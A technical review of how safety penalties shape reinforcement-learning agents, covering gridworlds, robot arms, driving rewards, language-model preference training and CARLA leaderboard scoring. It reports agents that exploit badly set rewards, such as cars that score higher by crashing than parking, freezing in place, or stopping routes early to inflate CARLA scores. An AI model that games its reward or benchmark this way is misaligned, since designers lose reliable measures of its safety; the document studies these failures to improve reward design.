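A penalty can also be too large for an agent that is still learning. Massiani and colleagues argue that a safe policy never incurs the penalty, but this applies to the finished policy, and an untrained agent incurs it often. Suppose an untrained agent that wanders around an island reaches its goal in 2 per cent of episodes and falls into the water in 60 per cent. With a reward of 50 for the goal and a penalty of 50 for the water, wandering is worth 1 − 30 = −29 on average, whereas pacing on dry land is worth 0. Doubling the penalty lowers the value of wandering to −59. The agent therefore learns to stay where it is and never collects the experience it needs to learn a safe route.

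*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a deep Q-network trained on Island Navigation, a gridworld in which an agent must reach a goal without entering water. The experiment used four versions of the map so that the agent could not memorise one route. Falling into the water brought a penalty and ended the episode. The agent explored at first, but the network soon gave all actions similarly low values, including those far from the water. The agent then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended after 100 steps.

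When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to the agent's input, the same algorithm learned to tell risky squares from safe ones and reached the goal. Agents rarely receive such information, so the researchers also trained a network to predict how many steps away the next violation is, and gave its predictions to the agent. The comparison varied the agent's information but not the penalty, so it doesn't show how large a penalty has to be before the agent freezes.

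Even a very small penalty can stop an agent from learning its task. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, trained agents to cross a simulated city in which some areas are always forbidden and others are off limits during school hours. Reaching the goal earns 1, and a violation ends the episode. On the larger of two maps, an agent without a penalty learned to reach the goal, but the average return was zero with every penalty tested (0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1). The smallest penalty was only a tenth of the reward for success, and an agent that knew the safe route would never have incurred it.

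These agents committed few violations, between 139 and 147 over all of training, so a designer who looked only at that figure would wrongly conclude that the penalty worked. On the smaller map, where the goal was easier to find, agents learned the task at every penalty. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 reduced violations from 112 to 99, with a low of 94 at a penalty of 0.9. With five runs per setting and standard errors of up to 9, the differences between neighbouring penalties mean little.

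### Large penalties in preference training

Developers also train language models on pairs of answers to the same question, labelled to show which answer is more helpful and whether each is safe. There is no exploration in this kind of training, but a large penalty can still cause problems. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, subtract a penalty $C$ from the reward for every unsafe answer. Their training loss contains the factor

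$$e^{-C(s_w - s_l)},$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are 1 if the more helpful and the less helpful answer, respectively, are unsafe, and 0 otherwise. When only one of the answers is unsafe, this factor becomes enormous or almost vanishes as $C$ grows, which makes training unstable.

Researchers tried eight values of the penalty $C$, from 5 to 50, on a model with half a billion parameters. With small penalties, the model still gave too many unsafe answers. $C$ = 30 gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety. From 40 upwards, the results got worse, and the larger penalty no longer made the answers safer. The best value probably depends on the model and the scale of the rewards, so 30 may not be the right choice elsewhere.

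Nguyen and colleagues can get much of the effect of a very large penalty without using one. If the more helpful answer in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the labels so that the model learns to prefer the safe one. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair. A moderate $C$ then only has to widen the gap between safe and unsafe answers. This could also help in other settings where the order of two outcomes matters more than the distance between them.

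### Penalising contact but not closeness

Some penalties fail because they apply to the wrong event. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target behind two pillars. The arm could not sense the pillars, so it had to learn from experience roughly where they stood. It lost 0.2 reward for each step inside a pillar and 0.05 for every step it took, so the best path passed as close to the pillars as possible without touching them. Hao then tested the trained arm with thicker pillars.

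| Reward | Clearance at the training size | Safe success, pillar radius 30 mm (as in training) | Safe success, radius 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2, plus a penalty for closeness | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

A penalty 25 times as large had almost no effect on the clearance. A penalty 50 times as large had some effect, but only two of the ten agents trained with it succeeded safely more than half the time with the thickest pillars. The penalty for closeness, which started 80 mm from the surface, gave all 30 agents a wide enough margin but lengthened the arm's path by about 19 per cent.

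Raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 10 reduced the collision rate at the training size from 6.5 per cent to 1.0 per cent. But an arm incurs no penalty whether it passes 5 mm or 50 mm from a pillar, and neither a larger penalty nor a reward clamp changes that.

Hao also tried ending the episode at a collision. Without the penalty for closeness, the arm then ended up colliding in every episode, probably because it lost reward on most steps for being far from the target and a collision stopped those losses early. A larger penalty would help here.

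### Where a larger penalty works

The clearest success for a large penalty is in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), which compares its own method with a penalty baseline in two simulated tasks. In one, a vehicle follows a winding path designed to leave its lane. In the other, a drone flies a vertical loop whose top lies above a ceiling it must not cross. The penalized agent loses a fixed amount of reward for each step outside the permitted region. The researchers trained ten agents per method and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes.

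| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

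The task reward explains why the small penalty failed. At its farthest, the path is 2.5 metres from the centre of the lane, which is 0.7 metres beyond the permitted limit of 1.8 metres. On that step, a vehicle that stays at the limit loses 50 × (0.7/1.8)² ≈ 7.6 for its sideways error, whereas one that follows the path loses only the penalty of 1. The penalty was therefore below the threshold, and raising it to 1,000 put it well above the threshold.

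This task also had none of the problems that kept larger penalties from working elsewhere. The algorithm did not standardise rewards within groups, an agent that followed the path would leave the lane in every episode, and the path-following reward gave useful feedback at every step. Yun and colleagues tried only two values, so a penalty of 20 or 50 might have been just as safe with less loss of accuracy.

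Their own method avoids having to choose a penalty. It replaces each unsafe action with the nearest action that still lets a backup controller bring the system to safety, and it trains the agent with this correction in place. Its safety guarantee requires an accurate model of how the system moves, while a penalty can be used without one.

### Growing penalties

A penalty that starts small and grows gives the agent time to learn the task first. The strongest evidence comes from Chane-Sane and colleagues' four-legged robot, which learned nothing with full penalties from the start but succeeded when most of them started small. However, the agent commits many violations while the penalty is small, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a public road.

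The penalty schedule also has to suit the task. A penalty that can only increase, such as the Minmax penalty, stays too large if it is overestimated early on. In GRPO, increasing the penalty further has little effect once it accounts for most of the spread in the group's rewards.

### Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier with a limit of zero is also a growing penalty. Ascari and colleagues varied how fast it grows on their larger map, with three runs per setting:

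| Multiplier step size | Return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 206 |

A return of about 0.6 means that the agent reliably reaches the goal. When the penalty grew slowly, the agent achieved this, which it did not do with any fixed penalty tested, but it committed hundreds of violations along the way. Faster growth reduced violations mainly because fewer agents learned the task. In the full comparison, the best Lagrangian agent had roughly a quarter fewer violations than an agent with no safety mechanism. The paper's own method, which learns how safe each manoeuvre is and makes the agent less likely to choose the dangerous ones, had 87 per cent fewer. On the smaller map, the best Lagrangian setting had 77 violations, compared with 94 for the best fixed penalty.

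The other results are mostly unfavourable. In Yun and colleagues' vehicle task, the Lagrangian method was far less safe than the fixed penalty of 1,000. Its results also depended heavily on the random seed, and at least one of the ten agents had no safe episodes. The multiplier may not have risen far enough before training ended. Mani and colleagues found that, in a driving simulator, a Lagrangian method with a more stable update completed only 7.6 per cent of drives and Constrained Policy Optimization completed 8.8 per cent. They attribute such results to excessive caution.

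On SafeTask, GRPO was almost as harmful with the multiplier as without it. If GRPO standardises a reward that includes the multiplier's penalty, that penalty's effect has the same limit as a fixed penalty's. The multiplier did better with one model on CAPE-Bench, another of Dong and colleagues' benchmarks, in which a hidden fact determines whether the agent has permission to act. It reduced Gemma's violation rate from 98.6 to 67.6 per cent, but Qwen's rose from 86.3 to 91.4 per cent.

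Lagrange multipliers are still useful when the designer can state an acceptable rate of violations and the agent has enough training time to settle at that rate. The evidence for them is much weaker when the acceptable rate is zero.

### Risk-averse objectives

Dong and colleagues' preferred solution is to stop maximising the average reward. Their objective gives bad outcomes extra weight, as a person does who buys insurance. Suppose acting directly has a probability $p$ of losing Δ, and a check that removes the risk costs δ. An agent that maximises the average checks only if δ is at most $p$Δ. A risk-averse agent checks if

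$$\delta \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\kappa\Delta}\right),$$

where κ measures its aversion to risk. With $p$ = 0.1, Δ = 1.5 and κ = 2, the first agent will pay up to 0.15 for the check and the second up to 0.53. Raising Δ from 1.5 to about 5.3 would make the first agent willing to pay 0.53 as well, so risk aversion is not the only way to get this behaviour. Its advantage is that it can still work after GRPO has rescaled the rewards.

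The method, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), first standardises the rewards in a group to give values $z_i$. It then calculates

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}}, \qquad \hat A_i = 1 - G\,w_i.$$

In the earlier group with one violator at −1, the advantage is −6.9 for the violator, 0.97 for checking and 0.98 for acting directly. Checking and acting directly now receive almost equal credit, whereas under GRPO acting directly received nearly four times as much as checking. The violator receives nearly all the blame. The agent cannot avoid blame by doing nothing, because failing to finish a task also earns a low reward.

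On SafeTask, TAP was the only training method that made all three models safer, and they still completed at least 94 per cent of tasks when there was no hazard. On CAPE-Bench, Qwen's violation rate fell from 31.2 per cent before training to zero. However, Qwen caused harm in two thirds of the hazardous SafeTask episodes. OLMo improved by only three points, which is weak evidence because nearly all the results come from a single training run.

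TAP can also go wrong when violations are rare. In a group of eight attempts with no violation, the only one that checks ranks worst, with an advantage of −6.9. TAP therefore needs groups large enough to include some real failures.

Risk aversion can also greatly reduce ordinary reward. Dong and colleagues tested GRPO and TAP on a choice between shares, Treasury bills and cash, using American returns from 1927 to 2025. GRPO chose shares and earned an average of 12.2 per cent a year, while TAP chose Treasury bills and earned 3.3 per cent. Many investors would regret choosing Treasury bills, but the same degree of caution could be sensible for an agent about to delete a company's only copy of its prices.

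## What the agent does after a violation

The main objection to a reward clamp with a constant ζ is that it makes the agent indifferent to what it does after a violation, because every later action earns the same reward. Adalat and Belardinelli intend the clamp both for failures that end the episode and for hazards after which the episode continues. Indifference does no harm if the episode ends, since the agent has no decisions left to make. But the episode continues in their own example, a self-driving car that runs a red light. Such a car could still brake, stop at the next light and avoid a cyclist ahead, but under the clamp it has no incentive to do so.

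In the red-light example with ζ = −1, the car that crosses at step 8 finishes with −6 whether it drives carefully for the rest of the trip or hits a cyclist at step 10. Without the clamp, the car would at least lose the reward for driving on if a collision stopped it.

If the collision ends the episode, the car gains from crashing, because it receives −1 for only three steps instead of 13 and finishes with a total reward of 4.

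An indifferent agent's behavior depends on the learning algorithm. A neural network may keep driving much as it did before, because the road looks the same, but training no longer corrects the mistakes it makes after the violation. Algorithms that give the agent a bonus for acting randomly lead to worse behavior. Once the reward is constant, the agent can increase only the bonus, so the best policy picks every action, including swerving into traffic, with equal probability.

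### Whether the agent needs to learn what comes next

Sun and colleagues, whose method ends the episode at the violation, answer this objection by arguing that an ideal policy never breaks the rule, so the agent doesn't need to learn how to proceed afterwards. They also compare the agent with people, who they say tend to stop at once when they meet danger and rarely learn to behave safely in it. This comparison is weak, since pilots practise engine failures in simulators, but the argument about ideal policies is sound if the environment has no randomness and the agent starts where it can obey the rule.

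Trained policies are rarely ideal. Even with a penalty of 1,000, the drone in Yun and colleagues' tests left its permitted region in about one episode in a thousand. At that rate, a fleet of cars making 10,000 trips a day would commit about ten violations daily, each leaving the car in a situation it had never learned to handle.

Random events can also cause violations, even under the best possible policy. Ganai and colleagues point out that this may be true of a large part of the state space.

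The agent may also start in an irrecoverable state, like the car in the earlier example, which is travelling at 20 metres per second and is 30 metres from a pedestrian. Full braking halves the car's speed at impact and so cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, but a constant clamp gives the same reward whether or not the car brakes.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) presents a learning algorithm with a similar indifference. The paper calls a state potentially unsafe if every available action has some chance of leading towards a violation. In such a state, the algorithm ignores safety and picks the action with the highest expected reward, even if that action carries a 99 per cent risk and another carries a 1 per cent risk.

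Xiong and colleagues still prove that if the agent starts where complete safety is possible, its total violations grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average per step falls towards zero. The proof relies on the agent learning to stay out of potentially unsafe states, so the result is of little use for an agent that cannot avoid them.

Sun and colleagues' reply is most convincing when something else, such as an emergency braking system or a human operator, takes control at the violation, because the learned policy then has no further decisions to make. If the policy stays in control, it needs to learn how to limit the damage.

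### A graded clamp

One repair is to subtract a cost for harm from the clamped reward. From the violation onward, the agent receives

$$r_t = \zeta - h_t, \qquad \zeta \le 0,\; h_t \ge 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the cost of any harm at step $t$. No step can earn more than zero, so the reward-to-go after a violation still cannot be positive. But the agent now does better if it causes less harm.

In the red-light example, suppose the agent receives a penalty of 2 for running a second red light and 30 for hitting a cyclist. It receives no extra penalty for running the first red light.

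| What the car does after running the light at step 8 | Return, constant clamp at −1 | Return, graded clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Drives carefully to the end | −6 | −6 |
| Runs a second red light | −6 | −8 |
| Hits a cyclist; the episode continues | −6 | −36 |
| Hits a cyclist at step 10; the episode ends | 4 | −26 |

The last row shows that the collision penalty must not be too small. A collision at step 10 spares the car ten steps at −1, so the car would gain by crashing if the penalty were below 10. The designer can avoid this by setting ζ to 0, if a clamp at zero is enough to deter the first violation, or by applying the per-step penalties for all the remaining steps when an episode ends early.

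The cost $h_t$ also has to cover everything the designer cares about. A car that gets no reward for driving may stop in the middle of the junction unless $h_t$ includes blocking traffic. The cost should also include harm at the violating step, so that hitting a pedestrian is penalized more than crossing an empty junction on red.

As the agent gets better at obeying the rule, it spends less time in the states that follow a violation and has fewer chances to learn what to do there. To make up for this in a simulator, the designer can start some training episodes just after a violation, with the violation flag already on.

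### Effects on choices before the violation

The graded clamp's extra penalty cannot make breaking the rule more attractive. It does not change the return of a policy that never breaks the rule, and it does not raise the return of any other policy. So if the best policy under the constant clamp never breaks the rule, it is still the best under the graded clamp.

If the agent can always avoid further harm after a violation, the best return from that point is the same under both clamps. Once the agent has learned how to avoid that harm, the extra penalty therefore does not affect its earlier choices.

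An extra penalty for collisions can change the agent's earlier choices when it cannot rule out a violation. Suppose a car must take one of two icy roads. On the first, it has a 10 per cent chance of sliding through a red light at an empty junction. On the second, the chance is 5 per cent, but the slide always ends in a collision. Suppose also that a violation lowers the return by 22 under the constant clamp, as at the early red light, where the reward-to-go would fall from 9 to −13. The expected loss is then 2.2 on the first road and 1.1 on the second, so the car takes the second. Adding a collision penalty of 30 raises the expected loss on the second road to 0.05 × (22 + 30) = 2.6, so the car takes the first.

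The graded clamp has doubled the chance of a violation but made collisions less likely. This seems the better choice for road traffic, though a designer who wants the fewest possible violations would call it a distortion.

A very high penalty can also stop the agent from doing its job. Suppose a self-driving car earns a reward of 16 for each trip, and each trip carries an unavoidable one-in-a-thousand risk of a collision. If the penalty for a collision is more than about 16,000, the car gets a higher expected reward by staying parked. The designer may want this, but should choose it deliberately.

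### Pursuing reward where safety is possible

Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), a method by Ganai and colleagues, gives the agent a different objective depending on whether it can still be safe. If it can, the agent maximises its reward without committing any violations. Otherwise, it minimises the total damage, which usually also means returning to safety.

Let φ*(s) be the probability of a violation from state $s$ under the safest policy, $V^\pi(s)$ the expected reward-to-go and $V_c^\pi(s)$ the expected discounted sum of safety costs. The objective is

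$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\varphi^*(s))\,V^\pi(s) - \varphi^*(s)\,V_c^\pi(s)\right],$$

with the requirement that $V_c^\pi(s) = 0$ at every starting state where safety is achievable. Without randomness, φ* is either 0 or 1, so only one of the two terms applies. In a random environment the agent weighs both.

The training algorithm enforces the requirement with a Lagrange multiplier λ and replaces φ* with a learned estimate $p$. Relative to the reward, the safety cost then has a weight of

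$$\lambda + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This adds 1 to λ when the estimated risk is 50 per cent and 99 when the risk is 99 per cent. As safety becomes harder to achieve, the agent gives up reward to limit the damage.

Ganai and colleagues prove that, without randomness, the agent will return to the viability kernel, where it can stay safe, if some policy can get there and the discount factor is close enough to 1. The agent may commit more violations on the way back, but only a limited number, whereas an agent that never returns keeps committing them.

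Whether the agent returns after a violation can depend on the discount factor γ. Suppose returning takes five steps that each incur a penalty of 1, while staying outside incurs a penalty of 1 every ten steps. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty is 4.9 for returning and 9.5 for staying outside, so the agent returns. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 4.1 and 0.5, so the agent stays outside.

A small test shows the difference between minimising total damage and minimising the worst violation. An agent controls the acceleration of a point, whose position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. The acceleration cannot exceed 0.5, so a point at position 4 moving outwards at speed 2 will reach position 8 before it can turn back. The cost is 1 for every step outside the limits.

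The researchers started two agents in states that were within the limits but from which a violation was certain. The RESPO agent brought the point back to the viability kernel after the violation. The other agent, trained with an earlier method called Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning, did not return. That method minimises the worst future violation, and returning could not reduce the worst cost below 1. A constant clamp removes the incentive to return in the same way.

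In six larger simulated tasks, with five runs per method, RESPO generally earned the highest reward among the safety methods and had few violations. In a task where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, the earlier method earned slightly more but had over three times as many violations. A Lagrangian method with a limit of zero had few violations but earned almost nothing. These results cover whole episodes, so only the test with the moving point isolates how well the agents behaved after a violation.

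RESPO also needs careful tuning. The estimate $p$ should describe the safest policy, but the algorithm has to learn it from the current one. If $p$ changes too quickly, it reflects the current policy's mistakes. If it changes too slowly, λ grows so large that the agent stops pursuing reward. Making the learning rate for $p$ ten times higher or lower roughly halved the reward, and changing it by a factor of 100 reduced the reward to almost nothing.

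RESPO can also rank safety rules. In one test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. The most important rule was not to hit the walls, followed by staying at least 0.5 metres apart. The drones were also supposed to stay within 0.8 metres of each other for communication. RESPO's drones never touched the walls, although they briefly broke both distance rules to get through. With three competing methods, which did not rank the rules, the drones hit the wall.

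Unlike a clamp, RESPO does not keep a record of past violations. A car that has run a red light and can now drive safely goes back to earning its ordinary reward. Only the multiplier deters the violation, so λ must exceed 4 in the red-light example, as a one-off penalty must.

### Duties that begin with a violation

Logicians have long studied contrary-to-duty obligations, which are rules about what to do after breaking another rule. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that must keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, must order more medicine next. The paper checks such duties by examining the states that follow a violation. In one test, the researchers forced the agent to break its main duty and then checked whether the second duty held.

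Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, cannot express these duties. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that this logic counts an act as obligatory if the agent does it in every ideal world, and a world with an empty cabinet is not ideal whether or not the agent places an order. A theory of such duties needs at least one more level, so that breaking a rule and making amends ranks above breaking it and not making amends. Like standard deontic logic, a constant clamp lacks this level after a violation, and the graded clamp adds it.

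*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) suggested penalties that depend on how many rules an agent breaks, but left open whether an agent could learn such duties from them. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, showed that an agent can, at least in a small game. A restraining bolt adds rewards for satisfying temporal-logic formulas to the agent's ordinary reward. In their version, each formula describes a violation and carries its own penalty.

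The agent is a merchant who collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. It must stay out of dangerous areas and receives a penalty of 5 for entering one. If bandits attack it there, it must hand over its goods or receive a penalty of 120. The researchers forced the merchant through one dangerous area but let it choose whether to enter a second. After 5,000 training episodes, it handed over its goods in the first area and avoided the second, although the dangerous route offered more resources.

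This result depends on resetting the monitor after each violation, so that the next violation brings a new penalty. Without the reset, Neufeld and colleagues explain, the merchant would also have entered the second area, because it would be "punished either way after the first violation". For ongoing duties, such as keeping something true until a deadline, the monitor instead returns to its previous state and can penalize the agent again while the breach continues.

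The researchers had a good reason to penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. In another example with γ = 0.9, they calculated that no single reward for each compliant step would work. It would have to exceed 103 to stop the merchant from taking forbidden wood, but stay below 60 to stop the merchant from lingering among the bandits to collect more rewards. Rewarding good conduct after a violation might also lead an agent to break the first rule just to earn the reward for making amends.

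Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), they calculate the penalties instead. They treat each rule as a separate objective, find the policies that are best for at least one set of penalties, then solve for the smallest penalties that produce the right policy. For the same two rules, the smallest penalties are about 2.9 and 67.7. They prove that the resulting policy minimises the discounted number of violations of the most important rule, then of the next, and so on.

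The calculation is slow, taking about two and a half hours for another pair of rules in this small game. The method also stores its values in tables, which makes it unsuitable for complex tasks such as driving.

The penalty for refusing to hand over the goods must be large because the goods are worth a lot to the merchant. Under a graded clamp, they would be worth nothing after the first violation, so any penalty for refusing, however small, would be enough. But the merchant would also lose its reason to go on to the market, even though it had to enter the first dangerous area. A graded clamp therefore suits tasks the agent should abandon after a violation, while restraining bolts and RESPO suit tasks it should still finish.

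A designer can also combine the two by giving the agent a fraction of the ordinary reward after a violation, small enough that the total reward for each step never exceeds zero. With ζ = −1 and half the usual reward for driving, the car would receive −0.5 for each step it moves and −1 for each step it stands still. This would give the car an incentive to finish the trip, but the designer would again have to make the penalties for harm large enough to outweigh the reward for driving.

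## Penalties for driving agents and how to test them

A designer can test the penalties in a driving agent's reward function with simple arithmetic before training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely, usually by writing to the researchers. Only one of the ten had published the full task: the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step.

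### A crash or a parked car

The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would choose the parked car, so it should have the higher return. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return.

A driving agent can get a higher return by driving and crashing than by staying parked if the penalty for a crash is small compared with the reward for making progress. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and crashes halfway through a 10 km trip. It has collected 5 points by then, so with any penalty below 5 its return is still higher than the 0 points for staying parked.

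The test needs no learning algorithm, so its results are easy to interpret. When a trained car crashes, the reward may be at fault, or the agent may have failed to maximise it. Many of the papers reported measures other than the return, which made it hard to tell which had happened.

### Kilometres per crash

A reward function that passes the first test may still tolerate far too much risk. The second test finds its indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Let $p$ be the probability that a trip succeeds, and write $G$ for the return. At the indifference point,

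$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

For every crash there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips, and the trip with the crash covers half the route. The distance per crash is therefore

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{trip length}.$$

In the example, a successful trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash 5 − $P$, where $P$ is the penalty. With $P$ = 20, a crash returns −15, so the car needs 1.5 successful trips to make up for each crash. It then drives 15 km on successful trips and 5 km before the crash, or 20 km per crash. In general, the break-even ratio of successful trips to crashes, $p/(1-p)$, is ($P$ − 5)/10. The car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses $P$ per crash, so it breaks even if it drives $P$ kilometres per crash. A designer who would tolerate one crash per million kilometres therefore needs a penalty of a million points.

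Knox and colleagues compared the nine reward functions with estimates of how often American drivers have crashes that the police record. Their most dangerous group was drunk 16- to 17-year-olds, whose rate they estimated as 37 times the rate for that age group. Even under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, driving was worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

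The test uses undiscounted returns, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training. This makes little difference if the risk is the same on every kilometre, because discounting shrinks each kilometre's reward and expected penalty by the same factor.

Extra rewards move the indifference point. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded or penalised driving habits as well as outcomes, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or for overtaking. If such rewards add another point per kilometre, a penalty of a million points puts the indifference point at one crash per 500,000 km instead of one per million km.

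The penalties were probably so low because of how the researchers chose them. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably. A penalty chosen this way suits the learning algorithm, but it may be unrelated to how many crashes people would accept. The review also discusses measuring rewards in money, which makes the required numbers look less extreme. If a kilometre of travel is worth 50 cents and one crash per million kilometres is tolerable, the cost of a crash is 500,000 dollars.

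### The same tests for a clamp

A reward clamp at ζ = 0 fails the first test. A car that crashes halfway keeps its 5 points and earns nothing further, which is still more than the 0 points for staying parked. If the clamp instead subtracts 1 point for each remaining kilometre, the crash returns 5 − 5 = 0, the same as staying parked.

A clamp of ζ per remaining kilometre has the same effect as a penalty of −5ζ if the car crashes at the halfway point, with 5 km left. To tolerate only one crash per million kilometres there, the designer would have to set ζ to −200,000. But the penalty for a crash 100 metres from the destination would then be only 20,000 points, so the designer would accept 50 times as much risk at the end of the trip as in the middle. A clamp alone therefore doesn't set the risk tolerance, but a designer can set it with a fixed penalty for crashing and use a clamp at zero to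 stop the car from earning the loss back.

At ζ = 0, the clamp makes a safe trip better than a crash by 5 points in this example. This is enough if the car can avoid crashes without losing reward, but not if it must give up some reward to do so. For a manoeuvre that gains 0.1 points, the agent would accept an extra 2 per cent chance of crashing halfway, since 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. With an additional penalty of a million points, it would accept an extra chance of only about one in ten million.

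### When the penalty keeps the car parked

Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a car with a realistic crash penalty may never learn to drive. Suppose a car that is still learning crashes once every 50 km. With a penalty of a million points, it loses an average of 20,000 points per kilometre and gains 1, so it scores best by staying parked. Agents in other tasks have stopped exploring under much smaller penalties.

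The review suggests starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the collision penalty during training until it reaches its true value. For the beginner in the example, a penalty of 20 would leave an average gain of 0.6 points per kilometre. Once the car drives 1,000 km between crashes, the penalty could rise to several hundred. The lower values are a temporary aid to learning, and the true penalty remains part of the task throughout. If the car still crashes too often at the full penalty, it will go back to staying parked, which is correct for a car that isn't safe enough to drive.

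Even with the schedule, an agent can learn from a crash penalty only if it crashes, and a car that crashes once per million kilometres will rarely do so in training.

### Penalties graded by severity

The simplest collision penalty is a single negative number. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, found it in many papers and criticise it for treating a minor bump like a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. Some researchers set different penalties for hitting pedestrians, vehicles and objects. Others use the damage, which is easy to calculate in a simulator but very difficult on a real road. A more practical formula uses the car's speed at impact:

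$$r = -x\,(v^2 + 0.5).$$

With $x$ = 1 and $v$ in metres per second, the penalty is 225.5 points for a crash at 15 metres per second and 25.5 points for one at 5 metres per second. Squaring the speed is sensible because kinetic energy also grows with the square of speed.

However, a graded penalty is small for gentle collisions, only 1.5 at 1 metre per second. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car that meets a stationary obstacle in its path and loses reward for every moment it waits. If it waits long enough, the total loss exceeds the penalty for driving into the obstacle. A designer using a graded penalty should therefore run the crash test with the mildest collision as well as a typical one.

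A recent reward function shows the same problem. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car that adapts to its passenger's preferred driving style. The fixed part of the reward includes a collision penalty of

$$-w\,(5 + 0.1a),$$

where $a$ is the acceleration at impact and $w$ depends on what the car hits. With their listed weight of 1.7 and an impact of 100 metres per second squared, the penalty is 25.5, and the end of the episode costs another 5. Unnecessary idling costs 3.5 per step, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. Nine steps of idling therefore cost more than the crash.

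If the idling penalty applies to a car that never sets off, a parked car loses about 700 points before the episode ends for lack of progress, and this reward function clearly fails the first test. A car that reaches its destination safely still scores much higher than either, so the flaw matters mainly when the agent can't find a safe way forward.

Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a graded collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky driving, based for example on the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something if everything kept moving as it does now. Like the penalty for closeness in the robot-arm experiment, the continuous penalty distinguishes a near miss from a safe pass.

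### CARLA's infraction factors

Many driving benchmarks multiply progress by a factor for safety instead of subtracting penalties. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has a public leaderboard on which the score for a route is the percentage completed times an infraction factor. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplies the score by a fixed number below 1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces this product with

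$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their weight.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Weight in 2.1 | Factor in 2.1 after one infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
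| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The first infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount under both formulas, but repeated infractions lower it much less under the new one. Ten collisions with vehicles reduce the score to 0.6 per cent of its value under the old formula and to 12.5 per cent under the new one.

CARLA changed the formula because cars could raise their scores by stopping early. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out why. Suppose infractions multiply the score by $I$ for each kilometre driven, on a route of $L$ kilometres. After a fraction $x$ of the route, the expected score is roughly

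$$100\,x\,I^{Lx}.$$

The first part of the score grows steadily with distance and the second shrinks exponentially, so the score peaks after $-1/\ln I$ kilometres, however long the route is. For the paper's own agent, $I$ was about 0.43, so it would have scored highest by stopping after 1.18 km of a roughly 10 km route.

Stopping the car after 1.5 km raised its average score from 0.96 to 5.10, although the car drove no better and the share of the route it completed fell from 69 to 11 per cent.

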